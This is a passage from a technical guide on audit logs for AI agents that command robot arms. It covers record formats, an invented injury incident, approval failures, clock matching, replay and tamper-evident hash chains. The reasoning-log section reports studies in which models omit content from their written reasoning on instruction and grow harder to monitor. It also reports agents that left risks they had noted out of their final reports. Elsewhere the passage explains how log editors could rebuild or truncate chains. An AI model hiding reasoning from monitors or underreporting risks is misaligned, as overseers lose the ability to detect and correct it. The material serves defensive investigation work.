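The first version of Sharif's format, from March 2026, had no rule about when software must write a record. Sharif added rules in the August revision because a log written entirely after the event could follow the first version and still provide no evidence that a check had prevented anything. Each record must now state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. Before execution, the software must log any decision to deny an action or refer it to a person. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif expects two records for any action that changes something outside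 the agent, one before the action and one after.

In Sharif's design, the earlier of those two records already contains the decision, so a crash during the check could still leave no record of the request. A robot log should record the request separately, before the check begins.

A "before" label is also easy to get wrong. In Sharif's payment example, the agent checks a customer against a sanctions list. The record of that call is labeled "pre_execution" but includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which can't be measured until the call ends. This is probably a mistake in the example, but in a real log it would suggest that someone wrote or changed the record after the call.

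Writing the request first adds little delay. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* measured a median of 22 microseconds for an action record. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds for a digitally signed record. An arm moving at 0.9 metres per second would travel less than 2 millimetres in that time.

When the log can't accept a record, for instance because the disk is full, OpenClaw lets the agent continue even though evidence is lost. For a robot, it seems wiser to refuse new movements until the log works again, but an emergency stop should never wait for the log.

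If a log contains a request and an approval but no outcome, the command may never have left the software, or the robot may have finished the movement just before the network failed or stopped halfway when someone cut the power. Another record, written just before the command goes to the robot, narrows the possibilities.

| Records in the log | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| Request only | The check never finished, or its record is missing. The robot probably received nothing, provided that every command has to pass the check. |
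| Request and refusal | Software or a person refused the command. No outcome record should follow. |
| Request and approval | The command may not have left the software. |
| Request, approval and "sent" | The robot may have completed the movement, started it or ignored it. The robot's own data may settle which. |
| Outcome without a request | The command bypassed the recorder, or an earlier record is missing. |

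If the record of the next command shows the arm starting from the previous command's target, the previous movement very likely took place.

A robot log should record a command's outcome as "unknown" when no definite result is reported, so that the operator knows to check where the arm is before sending another command. Sharif's format has five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated (referred to a person or a higher-authority system). Under that format, monitoring software should record "failure" when a session ends in a crash. That could mislead someone reading a robot's log, because an arm can complete its movement after the agent's software has crashed. OpenClaw has a separate "unknown" status for cases where the program that ran the tool doesn't report a definite result.

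### A worked example

In the following invented incident, an agent uses a robot arm to move sample plates from a shelf to a reader. The safety policy limits the tool tip to 1.0 metre per second and requires a person to approve any speed above 0.5 metres per second. The command gateway, a program between the agent and the arm, writes every record. All speeds are those of the tool tip, and all positions are in the coordinate frame of the arm's base.

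```
RECORD 1 | session started | 2026-11-12 14:00:00.000 UTC
  session:      S-31
  instruction:  "Move the finished plates to the reader" (user-12)
  agent:        plate-agent 2.4.1
  robot:        arm-03, gripper-2, calibration 18
  policy:       arm-policy version 7

RECORD 2 | command requested | 14:02:10.120
  command:      C-101
  model:        model-A, October 2026 version
  action:       move to x 0.60, y 0.20, z 0.30 m at 1.2 m/s
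  arm state:    x 0.10, y -0.40, z 0.30 m, read at 14:02:10.090

RECORD 3 | command rejected | 14:02:10.124
  command:      C-101
  policy:       arm-policy version 7
  rule:         maximum speed; limit 1.0 m/s, requested 1.2 m/s

RECORD 4 | command requested | 14:02:14.300
  command:      C-102 (follows C-101)
  model:        model-A, October 2026 version
  action:       move to x 0.60, y 0.20, z 0.30 m at 0.9 m/s
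  arm state:    x 0.10, y -0.40, z 0.30 m, read at 14:02:14.270

RECORD 5 | validation passed, approval required | 14:02:14.304
  command:      C-102
  policy:       arm-policy version 7
  rule:         approval above 0.5 m/s; requested 0.9 m/s

RECORD 6 | approval prompt shown | 14:02:15.010
  command:      C-102
  approver:     operator-07
  text shown:   "Move plate to reader. Allow?"
  image shown:  camera 1, taken at 14:01:52.000

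RECORD 7 | command approved | 14:02:31.200
  command:      C-102
  approver:     operator-07
  answer:       "y"

RECORD 8 | command sent | 14:02:31.450
  command:      C-102
  speed sent:   0.9 m/s
  approval use: 1 of 1

RECORD 9 | outcome reported | 14:02:32.110
  command:      C-102
  reported by:  arm controller
  result:       stopped before target, unexpected contact force
  top speed:    0.88 m/s, measured
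  arm state:    x 0.39, y -0.06, z 0.30 m

RECORD 10 | incident reported | 14:09:40.000
  command:      C-102
  reported by:  operator-07
  note:         "Arm struck technician on the forearm"
```

The records suggest that the arm was not moving at the illegal speed the agent asked for in C-101. The safety layer rejected that command, the log has no "sent" record for it, and the controller measured a top speed of 0.88 metres per second during C-102. Without these records, someone who remembered the request after the accident might assume that the arm was moving at that speed.

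The agent doesn't appear to have worked around the speed limit either. After its first request was rejected, it asked again at a permitted speed, which is a reasonable response. The first request still belongs in the investigation, because investigators need to find out why the agent requested such a high speed.

The approval prompt didn't show operator-07 the speed of the movement, and its camera image was 23 seconds old when the prompt appeared. The image was 39 seconds old by the time the operator answered, and a technician could have walked up to the arm in that time. Without record 6, an investigator would probably infer from the log that the operator had knowingly accepted a movement at 0.9 metres per second.

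Investigators also need to examine the policy. The recorded state contains the arm's position but no reading from a sensor that detects people, and the only rules in the records concern speed. Version 7 of the policy appears to have allowed the same movement whether or not anyone was within reach, but investigators would have to confirm this in the policy itself.

These records don't show when the technician arrived or what the operator did during the 16 seconds before answering. The controller registered an unexpected force, which a misplaced box could also have caused, but it did not detect a person. Only the operator's note, written seven minutes later, mentions the technician.

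### Published record formats

None of the published formats would have preserved all of this. The table compares four of them. For RCAN, it covers only the fields that the protocol requires in its audit trail.

| Information | Sharif | RCAN | OpenClaw | *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between records | Outcome record should name the record that authorised the action | Message ID | Start and finish events for each tool call | Session, step and approval ID |
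| Person, agent and model | Agent and version; person and model optional | Sender of the command | Agent; person only if the user turns on an extra setting | Acting component and responsible party |
| Robot | No dedicated field | Robot's address | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Exact command | Digest only | Not required | Omitted | Full settings, with sensitive text in a restricted store |
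| State relied on | Optional digest of inputs | Not required | Omitted | Digests and labels of inputs |
| Rule and reason | Optional | Not required | Reason code | Checks and their results |
| What the approver saw | Optional digest | Not required | Omitted | Not specified |
| Outcome | Five values, without "unknown" | OK, blocked or error | Six final values, including "unknown" | Digests of outputs |

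Of the four, only RCAN was designed for robots, but a log with only its required fields would show the invented incident as two messages four seconds apart, one blocked and the other marked "ok" or "error". It would omit the speeds, the limit and the approver. RCAN also requires logs of "COMMAND and CONFIG" messages, but its list of message types has no CONFIG, so developers must decide for themselves how to record a change of settings.

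Sharif's format would keep more of the incident's structure but would store the settings of each command only as a digest, to protect private data. Investigators with a saved copy of the command could confirm that it was the original. Without one, they would have to guess the settings and compare digests, which is practical only if they already know nearly everything else in the command. Sharif tells developers who need the raw data to keep it in a separate system with restricted access, linked by record ID. A robot log requires that system because its readers need the actual speeds and positions.

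Sharif's format also has no obvious place to record an operator's plain approval, such as answering "y". It has a record for referring a decision to a person, but the field for that person's part is meant for cases where they intervene or override the agent.

None of these formats is an adopted standard. Sharif's is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual document with the status "I-D Exists", which means little more than that the draft is on file. The "Standards Track" label on the cover is the status Sharif intends for the document. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

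One IETF draft proposes an architecture for linking an agent's intent, delegation, authorization and execution, and another proposes a common format for agents' conversations. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) has the log's operator sign each record so that an agent can't forge its own records. That draft was due to expire on 27 November 2026.

RCAN 1.1.0 is also a draft, last updated in March 2026, and it binds only developers who choose to follow it. The format in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is a research proposal with a test implementation. OpenClaw's format has no formal status, but it is part of software that people use. For now, a laboratory would do best to write its own format and borrow the strongest parts of these: Sharif's rule about writing the record before execution, RCAN's robot address, OpenClaw's "unknown", and the full settings and approval counts from *Securing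 and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

### Should the log keep the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people disagree about whether an audit log should keep that text. In the invented incident, the reasoning might show why the agent asked for 1.2 metres per second, for example because it had copied the speed from an old script or had read the instruction as urgent.

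Keeping the agent's reasoning and other intermediate text gives investigators leads. If the agent wrote "the workspace is clear", they could check which image or sensor reading it had used. The text can also contain warnings that the final report leaves out. In the module-shadowing experiment described earlier, agents expressed awareness of a risk far more often than they mentioned the problem in their final reports. The text is hard to recover later because the same model may produce different reasoning on a rerun. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

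The case against relying on it has since grown stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

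One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

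AISI also explicitly told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not report how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that improving a model's basic training makes it better at solving problems without written reasoning, while later stages of training can give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI also concludes that monitoring will become harder, though it calls its two measures imperfect.

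These studies didn't test robot commands, but choosing a speed for an arm is much easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a capable model could do it without writing out its reasoning. An investigator shouldn't treat missing reasoning as a sign of concealment, or innocent reasoning as proof of an innocent cause. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

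On balance, the text of the model's reasoning is worth keeping, but separately from the main records. Because it may contain personal data, it can go in a restricted store, linked to the command ID and labeled as the model's own output. The label should also state whether the text is complete or a summary. Sharif's format keeps only a digest of the reasoning, which would give an investigator no leads unless someone had saved the text elsewhere.

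The same label should go on any numbers that come from the agent. Sharif's format has optional fields for the agent's own assessment of an action's risk and for the confidence behind a decision, both from 0 to 1. The payment example gives a risk of 0.12 and a confidence of 0.97. In a log full of measured speeds and positions, a reader could easily mistake that risk score for a measurement.

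## Does a recorded approval or refusal show what the robot did?

A recorded approval shows only that a person or a policy allowed a command. The software may fail to send it, the network may lose it, or the robot may receive it but not complete the movement. A log therefore needs separate evidence that the command was approved, sent, received and carried out. Refusals need checking too, because some software goes ahead with a command after a person has refused it.

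| Fact | Evidence for it | What may still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The operator's answer, or the policy that allowed the command | The software never sent the command |
| Sent | An entry by the program that passed the command to the robot | The network lost the message |
| Received | An acknowledgement from the robot's controller | The robot refused the command or couldn't perform it |
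| Carried out | Measurements of position, force or gripper opening | The movement didn't achieve its purpose |

### Approved but never sent, or declined and done anyway

The most detailed evidence on whether approvals and refusals control what happens next comes from software agents. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, set two requirements. After a refusal, the refused action must not happen, even if the software later reverses it. After an approval, the action must finish within a fixed number of turns, provided that it is still possible and the approval still stands. The work outstanding at any moment is

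pending = authorized − completed

where "authorized" is the set of actions that the latest decision allows, and "completed" is the set of actions that have demonstrably happened. If an operator approves moving plates A and B, then withdraws B, and the arm has moved A, nothing is pending.

The researchers checked the system's data to find out whether an action had happened, for example whether an order had been cancelled. They didn't rely on the agent's closing message or ask another model to judge.

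The first experiment used 100 cases from a simulated online shop and three models. Each model handled each case twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The agents completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks (97.7%) and carried out none of the 300 refused ones. Both conditions were needed because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect record on refusals. In one of the seven unfinished cases, an agent had approval for two cancellations, made the first and then asked again about the second. In another, an agent stopped to ask about a price difference, which may have been the right thing to do. In a further 3,300 runs, all with approvals, the completion rate was 97.9%.

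The second experiment kept the agents' requests fixed and tested the frameworks that pause an agent for approval and then resume it. One framework, CrewAI, recorded the approvals but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, because after certain kinds of pause it didn't put the approved step back in its schedule. A corrected copy carried out all 672. When Google's Agent Development Kit received approvals for two cancellations in one reply, it carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks tested with each model. It carried out both when the approvals came in separate replies.

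Approvals can also go out of date. In tests with a third framework, Agno, a user approved a bank transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, and the transfer went ahead anyway in all four approved runs.

In their third experiment, Deng and colleagues ran public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, 55 stopped when the reviewer chose "Reject" and four (6.8%) went ahead. Three of the four waited for an answer but never checked what it was, so they sent a reply to a customer, queued a video and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection route but marked the item as approved. All four passed an inspection that checked only whether an approval step was present.

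These rates don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use. The researchers looked for risky cases, and the 672 CrewAI runs repeated the same 42 proposed actions.

No test involved a machine or Strands Robots' approval gate, so the rates don't carry over to robots either. The same faults could well occur, though, because a robot's agent may run on the same kind of framework. An approved action that never happens can do as much harm as a mistaken refusal. An out-of-date approval is perhaps a bigger problem with robots than with bank transfers, because a bench that was clear when the operator said yes may have a beaker on it a minute later. The log should record the conditions an approval depended on and whether the software rechecked them before sending the command.

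A laboratory can adapt the paired test by proposing the same harmless movement twice, approving it once and declining it once, and checking the measured joint positions each time. In a real incident, investigators should look for a movement after each approval and confirm that the robot either stayed still after each refusal or moved because of another approved command.

### Sent but not received

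Wireless networks lose messages, and some robot protocols are built to tolerate this. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), usually called VDA 5050, is a German industry recommendation for directing fleets of mobile robots. To limit network traffic, it has the fleet software send orders and immediate actions on a "best effort" basis, so the network layer neither confirms delivery nor resends lost messages. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and continues to the last point the fleet software has released to it. If the software issues a new instruction in the meantime, the log may record it as sent while the robot continues under the old order. The robot's status messages can reveal the mismatch, but they are also sent on a best-effort basis.

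The most serious case is a lost stop command. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyses a warehouse robot that drives among people at up to 2 metres per second. Negri, who leads a robotics safety centre at Amazon, presented the analysis at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology workshop in March. In one hypothetical scenario from the hazard analysis, interference in the 2.4-gigahertz radio band, which Wi-Fi also uses, blocks an emergency stop. The system has no acknowledgements, so the loss goes unnoticed, and the timer that should react to a communication failure doesn't trip.

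Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge every safety command within 10 milliseconds, and that the sender repeat the command up to three times if no acknowledgement arrives. The target is delivery within 50 milliseconds, during which the robot would travel 10 centimetres. A log of such a system should record each attempt, because a single "stop sent" entry would not show the delay.

A stop command failed in a July 2019 accident described in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). A 95-kilogram remote-controlled aircraft stopped responding to its pilot during a demonstration in the south of England. A colleague operated the kill switch, a separate radio system for cutting the power, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, ran out of battery and crashed 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

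The kill switch had only a one-way link, so the crew couldn't have known it had failed until they needed it. A log on the laptop that controlled the switch could have shown that someone gave the command, but only a record from the aircraft could have shown whether it arrived. The aircraft had no recorder of the kind that researchers have proposed for robots as an "ethical black box". AAIB investigators couldn't establish the exact cause of the loss of control. Seven weeks after the accident, the operator wrongly told the aviation regulator in a report that the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch.

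### Received but not carried out

A robot's acknowledgement of a command may not show that the robot carried it out. Many drones use a message protocol called MAVLink. In MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, "accepted" means the command is valid and the drone will attempt it. The drone sends nothing further for most commands, but for long-running ones it can report its progress as a percentage and then send a final result.

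Some machines can't detect whether they carried out a command. According to PX4's *Grippers*, part of the documentation for an open-source drone autopilot, most grippers have no sensor that shows whether they are open, so the autopilot waits a set time and then assumes the gripper has finished. If no confirmation arrives, the mission continues after a longer wait, so that one lost message doesn't halt a delivery.

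A user's report on the PX4 forum, *PX4 command ACK and mission-completion mismatches in MAVLink handling*, gives two examples of how the record can mislead. In a simulation of version 1.14, a mission included one step for a gripper and one for a winch. The program that operates such equipment wasn't running, but the autopilot reported both steps as reached and flew on. In another test, the user sent the drone a destination outside its permitted area. The autopilot replied "accepted", put the drone into a holding mode and then refused the destination. The drone was safe, but anyone who read only the reply would think it had set off for that destination.

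The meaning of a result code can also differ between documents. One code means "will attempt" in MAVLink's description, but its comment in a PX4 message definition is "accepted and executed". A log should therefore store the original code with the protocol's name and version, and record a command as "completed" only if a measurement supports it.

Current models follow instructions much better than they handle objects, so a valid command often fails to produce the intended result. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on controlling simulated robots. The models scored 86% to 99% for following instructions, but 39% to 47% for general manipulation. All four scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp the rim.

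The control software in that study separately records the model's proposed actions, the commands the software issued and the observed outcomes. The proposals and commands can differ because the model may suggest several movements, and the software executes the highest-ranked one that passes its checks. A log that kept only the model's first choice could name a movement that the robot never attempted.

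*LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026) tested a log with measured outcomes, although the log was designed as a memory for the agent, not as a record for investigators. GPT-6 Astra planned tasks for a simulated robot arm. After each action, the software added a line with the command, how far the gripper's fingers were open and the gripper's height. If the motion planner had rejected the movement, the line read "NOT EXECUTED". In a comparison version, the model relied on a note that it rewrote at every step and a list of its last eight actions. In one task with a repeated movement, the model lost count after placing a cube for the third time when it used the note, but counted correctly when it used the log.

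Over 256 episodes with each type of memory, the model failed for reasons other than motion planning 12 times with the note and four times with the log. Overall success rates were similar because the motion planner caused most of the other failures. The model also saw different images in the two versions, so the log may not explain the whole difference.

If the gripper's fingers stop 4 centimetres apart, the gripper is probably holding something, but the log doesn't show whether it is the right cube. A reader needs a camera image to check that.

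### Matching commands with telemetry

To find out what a robot did after a command, an investigator has to find the matching telemetry. The command ID is the best link, if the robot's controller copies it into its acknowledgements and its own log. The simulated devices in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) acknowledge each command on arrival and report again when they finish the task. If both messages carried the same ID, an investigator could tell which commands a device had received and which it had reported finishing.

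Some protocols make it difficult to tell which command a robot accepted or refused. In *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*, a post on a developers' mailing list, a MAVLink user pointed out that a drone's acknowledgement gave the type of command but not its content. The same command type switches the motors on or off, so the user couldn't tell which of the two the drone had acknowledged. A gateway that has to use such a protocol can send one command at a time, wait for the reply, and log the reply under the ID the gateway gave that command.

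Camera images and joint positions usually carry no command ID, so investigators have to match them by time. This works only if the clocks agree. If a robot moves at speed v and its clock is wrong by Δt, the error in its apparent position is

Δx = v × Δt

If a robot is moving at 1 metre per second, a timing error of 200 milliseconds misplaces it by 20 centimetres. In a reconstruction of an injury, that could put the gripper on the wrong side of someone's hand.

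The same error can reverse the order of events. Suppose an operator approves a command at 12.000 seconds and the arm starts to move at 12.120. If the arm's clock is 200 milliseconds slow, its telemetry will show the movement starting at 11.920, 80 milliseconds before the approval. An investigator could easily conclude that the arm had moved without permission. Timestamps from two clocks can establish which event came first only if the events are further apart than the possible difference between the clocks.

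Computers can keep their clocks close together with the Network Time Protocol, which estimates the difference from an exchange of messages. An investigator can apply the same calculation to a logged command and its acknowledgement:

offset = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

Suppose the gateway's clock reads 0 milliseconds when it sends the command (t₁) and 32 when it receives the acknowledgement (t₄). The robot's clock reads 215 when it receives the command (t₂) and 217 when it replies (t₃). The offset is [(215 − 0) + (217 − 32)] / 2 = 200, so the robot's clock is 200 milliseconds ahead of the gateway's.

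The calculation assumes that both messages took equally long to arrive. Here they spent a total of 30 milliseconds in transit (32 minus the 2 that the robot took to reply), so the estimate could be wrong by up to 15 milliseconds, or 1.5 centimetres of travel at 1 metre per second. Clocks also drift, so the log should include such measurements taken throughout a session.

Some robots don't record the time of day. The timestamps in PX4's acknowledgements count microseconds since the system last started. To place these events in a wider timeline, an investigator needs a log entry that gives the time of day at each start.

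### Scripts and learned control policies

A controller that updates a robot's target 500 times a second issues 1.8 million commands an hour. That is too many to record individually in the audit log, as it is when a person controls the robot remotely. The audit log can instead identify whatever generated the commands, and telemetry can store the commands themselves.

Often a script generates the robot's commands, which, as Anthropic explains, lets devices work faster than the agent can reason. The log entry for the start of a script should identify the code by its digest, and a copy of the code should be kept elsewhere. If the approval record also contains a digest, a reader can compare the two to check whether the operator approved the version that ran.

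The start entry also needs the script's inputs, because the same alignment script will move a mirror differently if the target or the mirror's starting position is different. The end entry should give the reason the script stopped, such as normal completion, an error or a person's intervention.

The reason a script ended matters most when the script can end early. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the model can send a chain of up to six moves or waits that runs without further input from the model. Each step can include a check, such as whether the gripper has closed on something, and the chain stops at the first check that fails. Unless the log records the step at which the chain stopped, a reader may assume that the arm completed every step.

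A learned control policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. The log should identify the exact saved version of the network, not only its name. It should also record any random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) and the software that prepares the images. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of agents, lists fixed seeds among the fields that standard agent logs lack.

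Jiang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model hands control to a learned policy called π0.5. The model supplies a short instruction such as "pick up the green cube", a target point in the image, and the number of chunks to run, from one to eight. Each chunk has 16 steps, so one request can produce up to 128 steps. After each chunk, the software reports the gripper's lowest height and the opening of its fingers. An audit log could likewise have one entry for the request, a short summary of each chunk, and an entry for the end.

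### Replaying a command

If the log holds everything that went into a command, an investigator can recalculate the command and compare the results. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated system that guides a needle into the eye for an injection under the retina.

At each step, a neural network proposes five numbers. While the needle is lining up with its target, they adjust its position and angle. Once the line is fixed, the needle may only move along it, and a set of rules turns the proposal into a permitted action:

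a = μ × clip(b, ℓ, u)

Here b is the proposed value for one direction of movement, after an adjustment that can slow the needle near its target. The clip function moves a value outside the limits ℓ and u to the nearest limit, and μ is 1 if the direction is allowed and 0 if it isn't. For example, if the proposal is 0.9 forwards and 0.2 sideways, the upper limit for forward movement is 0.4, and sideways movement isn't allowed, the result is 0.4 forwards and 0 sideways. A final calculation converts the result into a physical movement of the needle.

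The rules can matter as much as the network, so a log that identified only the network would leave out much of what determined the movement. When the researchers added the rules and the final calculation to an existing network without retraining it, the share of procedures that completed every stage correctly rose from 12% to 90%.

For every step, the system saves the network's input, the stage of the procedure, each intermediate value, the final command and the settings in use. The replay starts from the saved input and uses the saved intermediate values only for comparison. It exactly reproduced all 96,350 commands from 500 simulated procedures.

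The researchers then recalculated commands with one rule switched off at a time. The command changed in the expected direction in 1,996 cases where the rule had been affecting the movement, and stayed the same in 3,139 cases where the rule should have made no difference. Investigators could use this method to find out whether a particular speed limit had affected a robot's command before an accident.

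In a third test, the researchers planted 2,496 faults, each of which broke one rule. They could never identify the broken rule from the outcome of the procedure alone. They could identify it from the final command in 44.2% of cases and from the full record in all cases. Real faults would probably be harder to find, because the planted faults all broke rules that the record covers.

An exact replay shows that the software produces the logged command from the logged inputs, but not that a needle followed the command. The simulation left out tissue, forces and errors in the robot's movement, so investigators would still need telemetry for a real procedure.

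Replay is harder when the command came from a language model on a provider's servers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random choice. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time an investigation begins. A model running locally with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly.

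*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) is more optimistic, calling the output of language models "nearly deterministic". It cites one study in which fixed settings reproduced over 98% of tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time, and another that got identical output on fixed hardware. For robot commands, 98% may not be enough, because a single changed digit could double a speed. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, a tool call of 50 tokens would match completely only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). This is a rough estimate, since mismatches are unlikely to be independent.

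Changes in the robot's surroundings also make an incident hard to reproduce. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how much agents vary between runs by giving them ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. With a real robot, the same command may return a different result, because the arm, the plates and the light may have changed since the incident. Investigators need the original images and sensor readings to give the model the same input again.

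*Causal Agent Replay* proposes saving the model's output and rerunning only the ordinary code around it. For a robot, this means keeping the exact tool call so that investigators can recalculate the safety check and the command that followed. They can also run the model many times on the saved input and count how often it makes the same request. If it asked for an illegal speed in 30 of 100 reruns, the original request was probably not a rare event, though the reruns wouldn't prove why the agent made it that day.

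## How can a reader tell that the log is complete and unaltered?

Replaying a command from its logged inputs proves little if someone changed those inputs after the accident. A reader has to consider five problems, and no single technique deals with all of them.

| Problem | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Later editing | Someone lowers a logged speed from 0.9 to 0.4 metres per second | A hash chain, if the editor can't rebuild it |
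| Deletion of the last records | Someone removes the entry that reports a collision | A digest of the complete log, held elsewhere |
| Events never written | A script sends commands straight to the motors | Comparison with the robot's own data |
| False entries made at the time | Software logs an approval that nobody gave | A second, independent record of the same event |
| Loss in a crash or power cut | The power fails before the last records reach the disk | Requests without outcomes, and a restart record that names the last one saved |

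### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each record contains a digest of the record before it. The digest of record n is

hₙ = H(rₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

where rₙ is the record's content, hₙ₋₁ is the previous record's digest, and ‖ means that the software joins the two end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The first record has no predecessor, so it contains a fixed value, usually zeros.

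Suppose a robot arm's log has four records. The digests below are invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session started on arm-03 | 0000 | 3f1a |
| 2 | Move requested at 0.9 m/s | 3f1a | b27c |
| 3 | Move approved and sent | b27c | 58e0 |
| 4 | Arm stopped after unexpected contact | 58e0 | c94d |

If someone changes the speed in record 2 to 0.4, a program that checks the chain recalculates that record's digest and gets, say, e615. Record 3 still contains the original digest, b27c, so the program reports a break. The editor could put e615 into record 3, but that would change record 3's own digest, which would no longer match the one stored in record 4. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate the digest stored in every later record.

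Deleting record 4 is easier, because records 1 to 3 still match one another and nothing in them indicates that there was a fourth. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), a draft log format for robots and AI systems with little computing power or no network connection, demonstrates this with a test chain of 12 records. The chain still passes the check without its last record, unless the checking program has the digest that the complete chain should end with.

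Microsoft's *Merkle chain for audit tamper evidence*, a design note for software that governs agents, lists deletion among the changes that a chain reveals. This is true if the deleted record was in the middle of the log, but not if it was the last record. The note also warns that the chain gives no protection if someone replaces the whole chain.

Whoever controls the log can change record 2, recalculate the digests of records 2 to 4 in a fraction of a second, and produce a chain with no breaks. The new chain ends in a different digest, perhaps 07ab instead of c94d, but a reader who never saw c94d cannot tell from the chain that anything changed.

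A "chain valid" result may also leave the content of the records unchecked. In PALA-1, the chain links only a short header for each record, and the header contains a digest of the record's content. An auditor can therefore check the chain without permission to read the commands. In one test case, changing a single bit of a record's content left the chain intact, and the software detected the change only when it compared the content with the digest in the header. A reader should ask whether the check included that comparison.

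### Keys and signatures

One way to prevent rebuilding is to mix a secret key into every digest, a method called HMAC. Someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't calculate valid digests. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, a guide for operators of a small orchestration program, advises keeping the key off the disk that holds the log. It also advises verifying the chain on a schedule, because discovering a break only after an accident is of little use.

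The key that checks an HMAC chain can also forge one. If a laboratory gives its key to an investigator, either of them could have produced the log. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the software signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The holder of the private key can still rewrite the log and sign it again, so a separate person or service should hold it. The service should also keep track of what it has signed, or it may sign a second version of a record it has already signed.

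A security chip can stop people from copying the key. But Sparysh and Verteletskyi point out that the chip will sign any chain the software gives it, including a new one that makes an old robot look new. A counter in the chip that can only go up would reveal that the chain had been restarted, but not every platform has one.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey dealt with a different threat, an intruder who takes over the logging computer, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). In their design, the computer replaces its key after every record with a digest of the old key, and erases the old one:

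kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ)

An intruder who breaks in at 3 p.m. finds only the current key. Since nobody can run H backwards, the intruder can't work out the 2 p.m. key and forge records from that time. They can still write false records from 3 p.m. onwards or delete the end of the log. The method also depends on a trustworthy party elsewhere holding the first key, because anyone who has it can calculate all the others. If a laboratory holds the first key itself, it can forge earlier records, so the log doesn't protect an injured technician against the laboratory.

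### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

To prove that one record belongs to a hash chain, a laboratory may have to hand over a large part of the log. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by combining digests in pairs. If d₁ to d₄ are the digests of four separate records, then

left = H(d₁ ‖ d₂)

right = H(d₃ ‖ d₄)

root = H(left ‖ right)

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the laboratory supplies record 2, d₁ and "right". The reader calculates d₂, then "left", then the root, and compares it with a root they already trust. They never see the other three records. Each level of the tree halves the number of digests, so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 digests.

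*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, 2009) applies such trees to logs kept by someone readers don't trust. The design gives short proofs that a record is in the log and that today's log extends an earlier version without changing it. An outsider who saved Monday's root can check on Friday that Monday's records are still there, unchanged, without storing the records.

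Robot cameras produce far more images than anyone wants to log separately, so PALA-1's robotics profile combines the digests of one second of images into a single record. In the test chain, that record covers 30 images, and five digests are enough to prove that any one of them belongs to it. A laboratory could therefore release the image from the moment of contact and withhold the other 29, which might show people not involved in the accident.

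When a level has an odd number of digests, some programs duplicate the last one to make a pair, which allows two different sets of records to produce the same root. PALA-1 instead moves the unpaired digest up a level.

Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. A laboratory with a few thousand records a day can verify its entire chain in moments and may not need a tree.

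### External anchors and write-once storage

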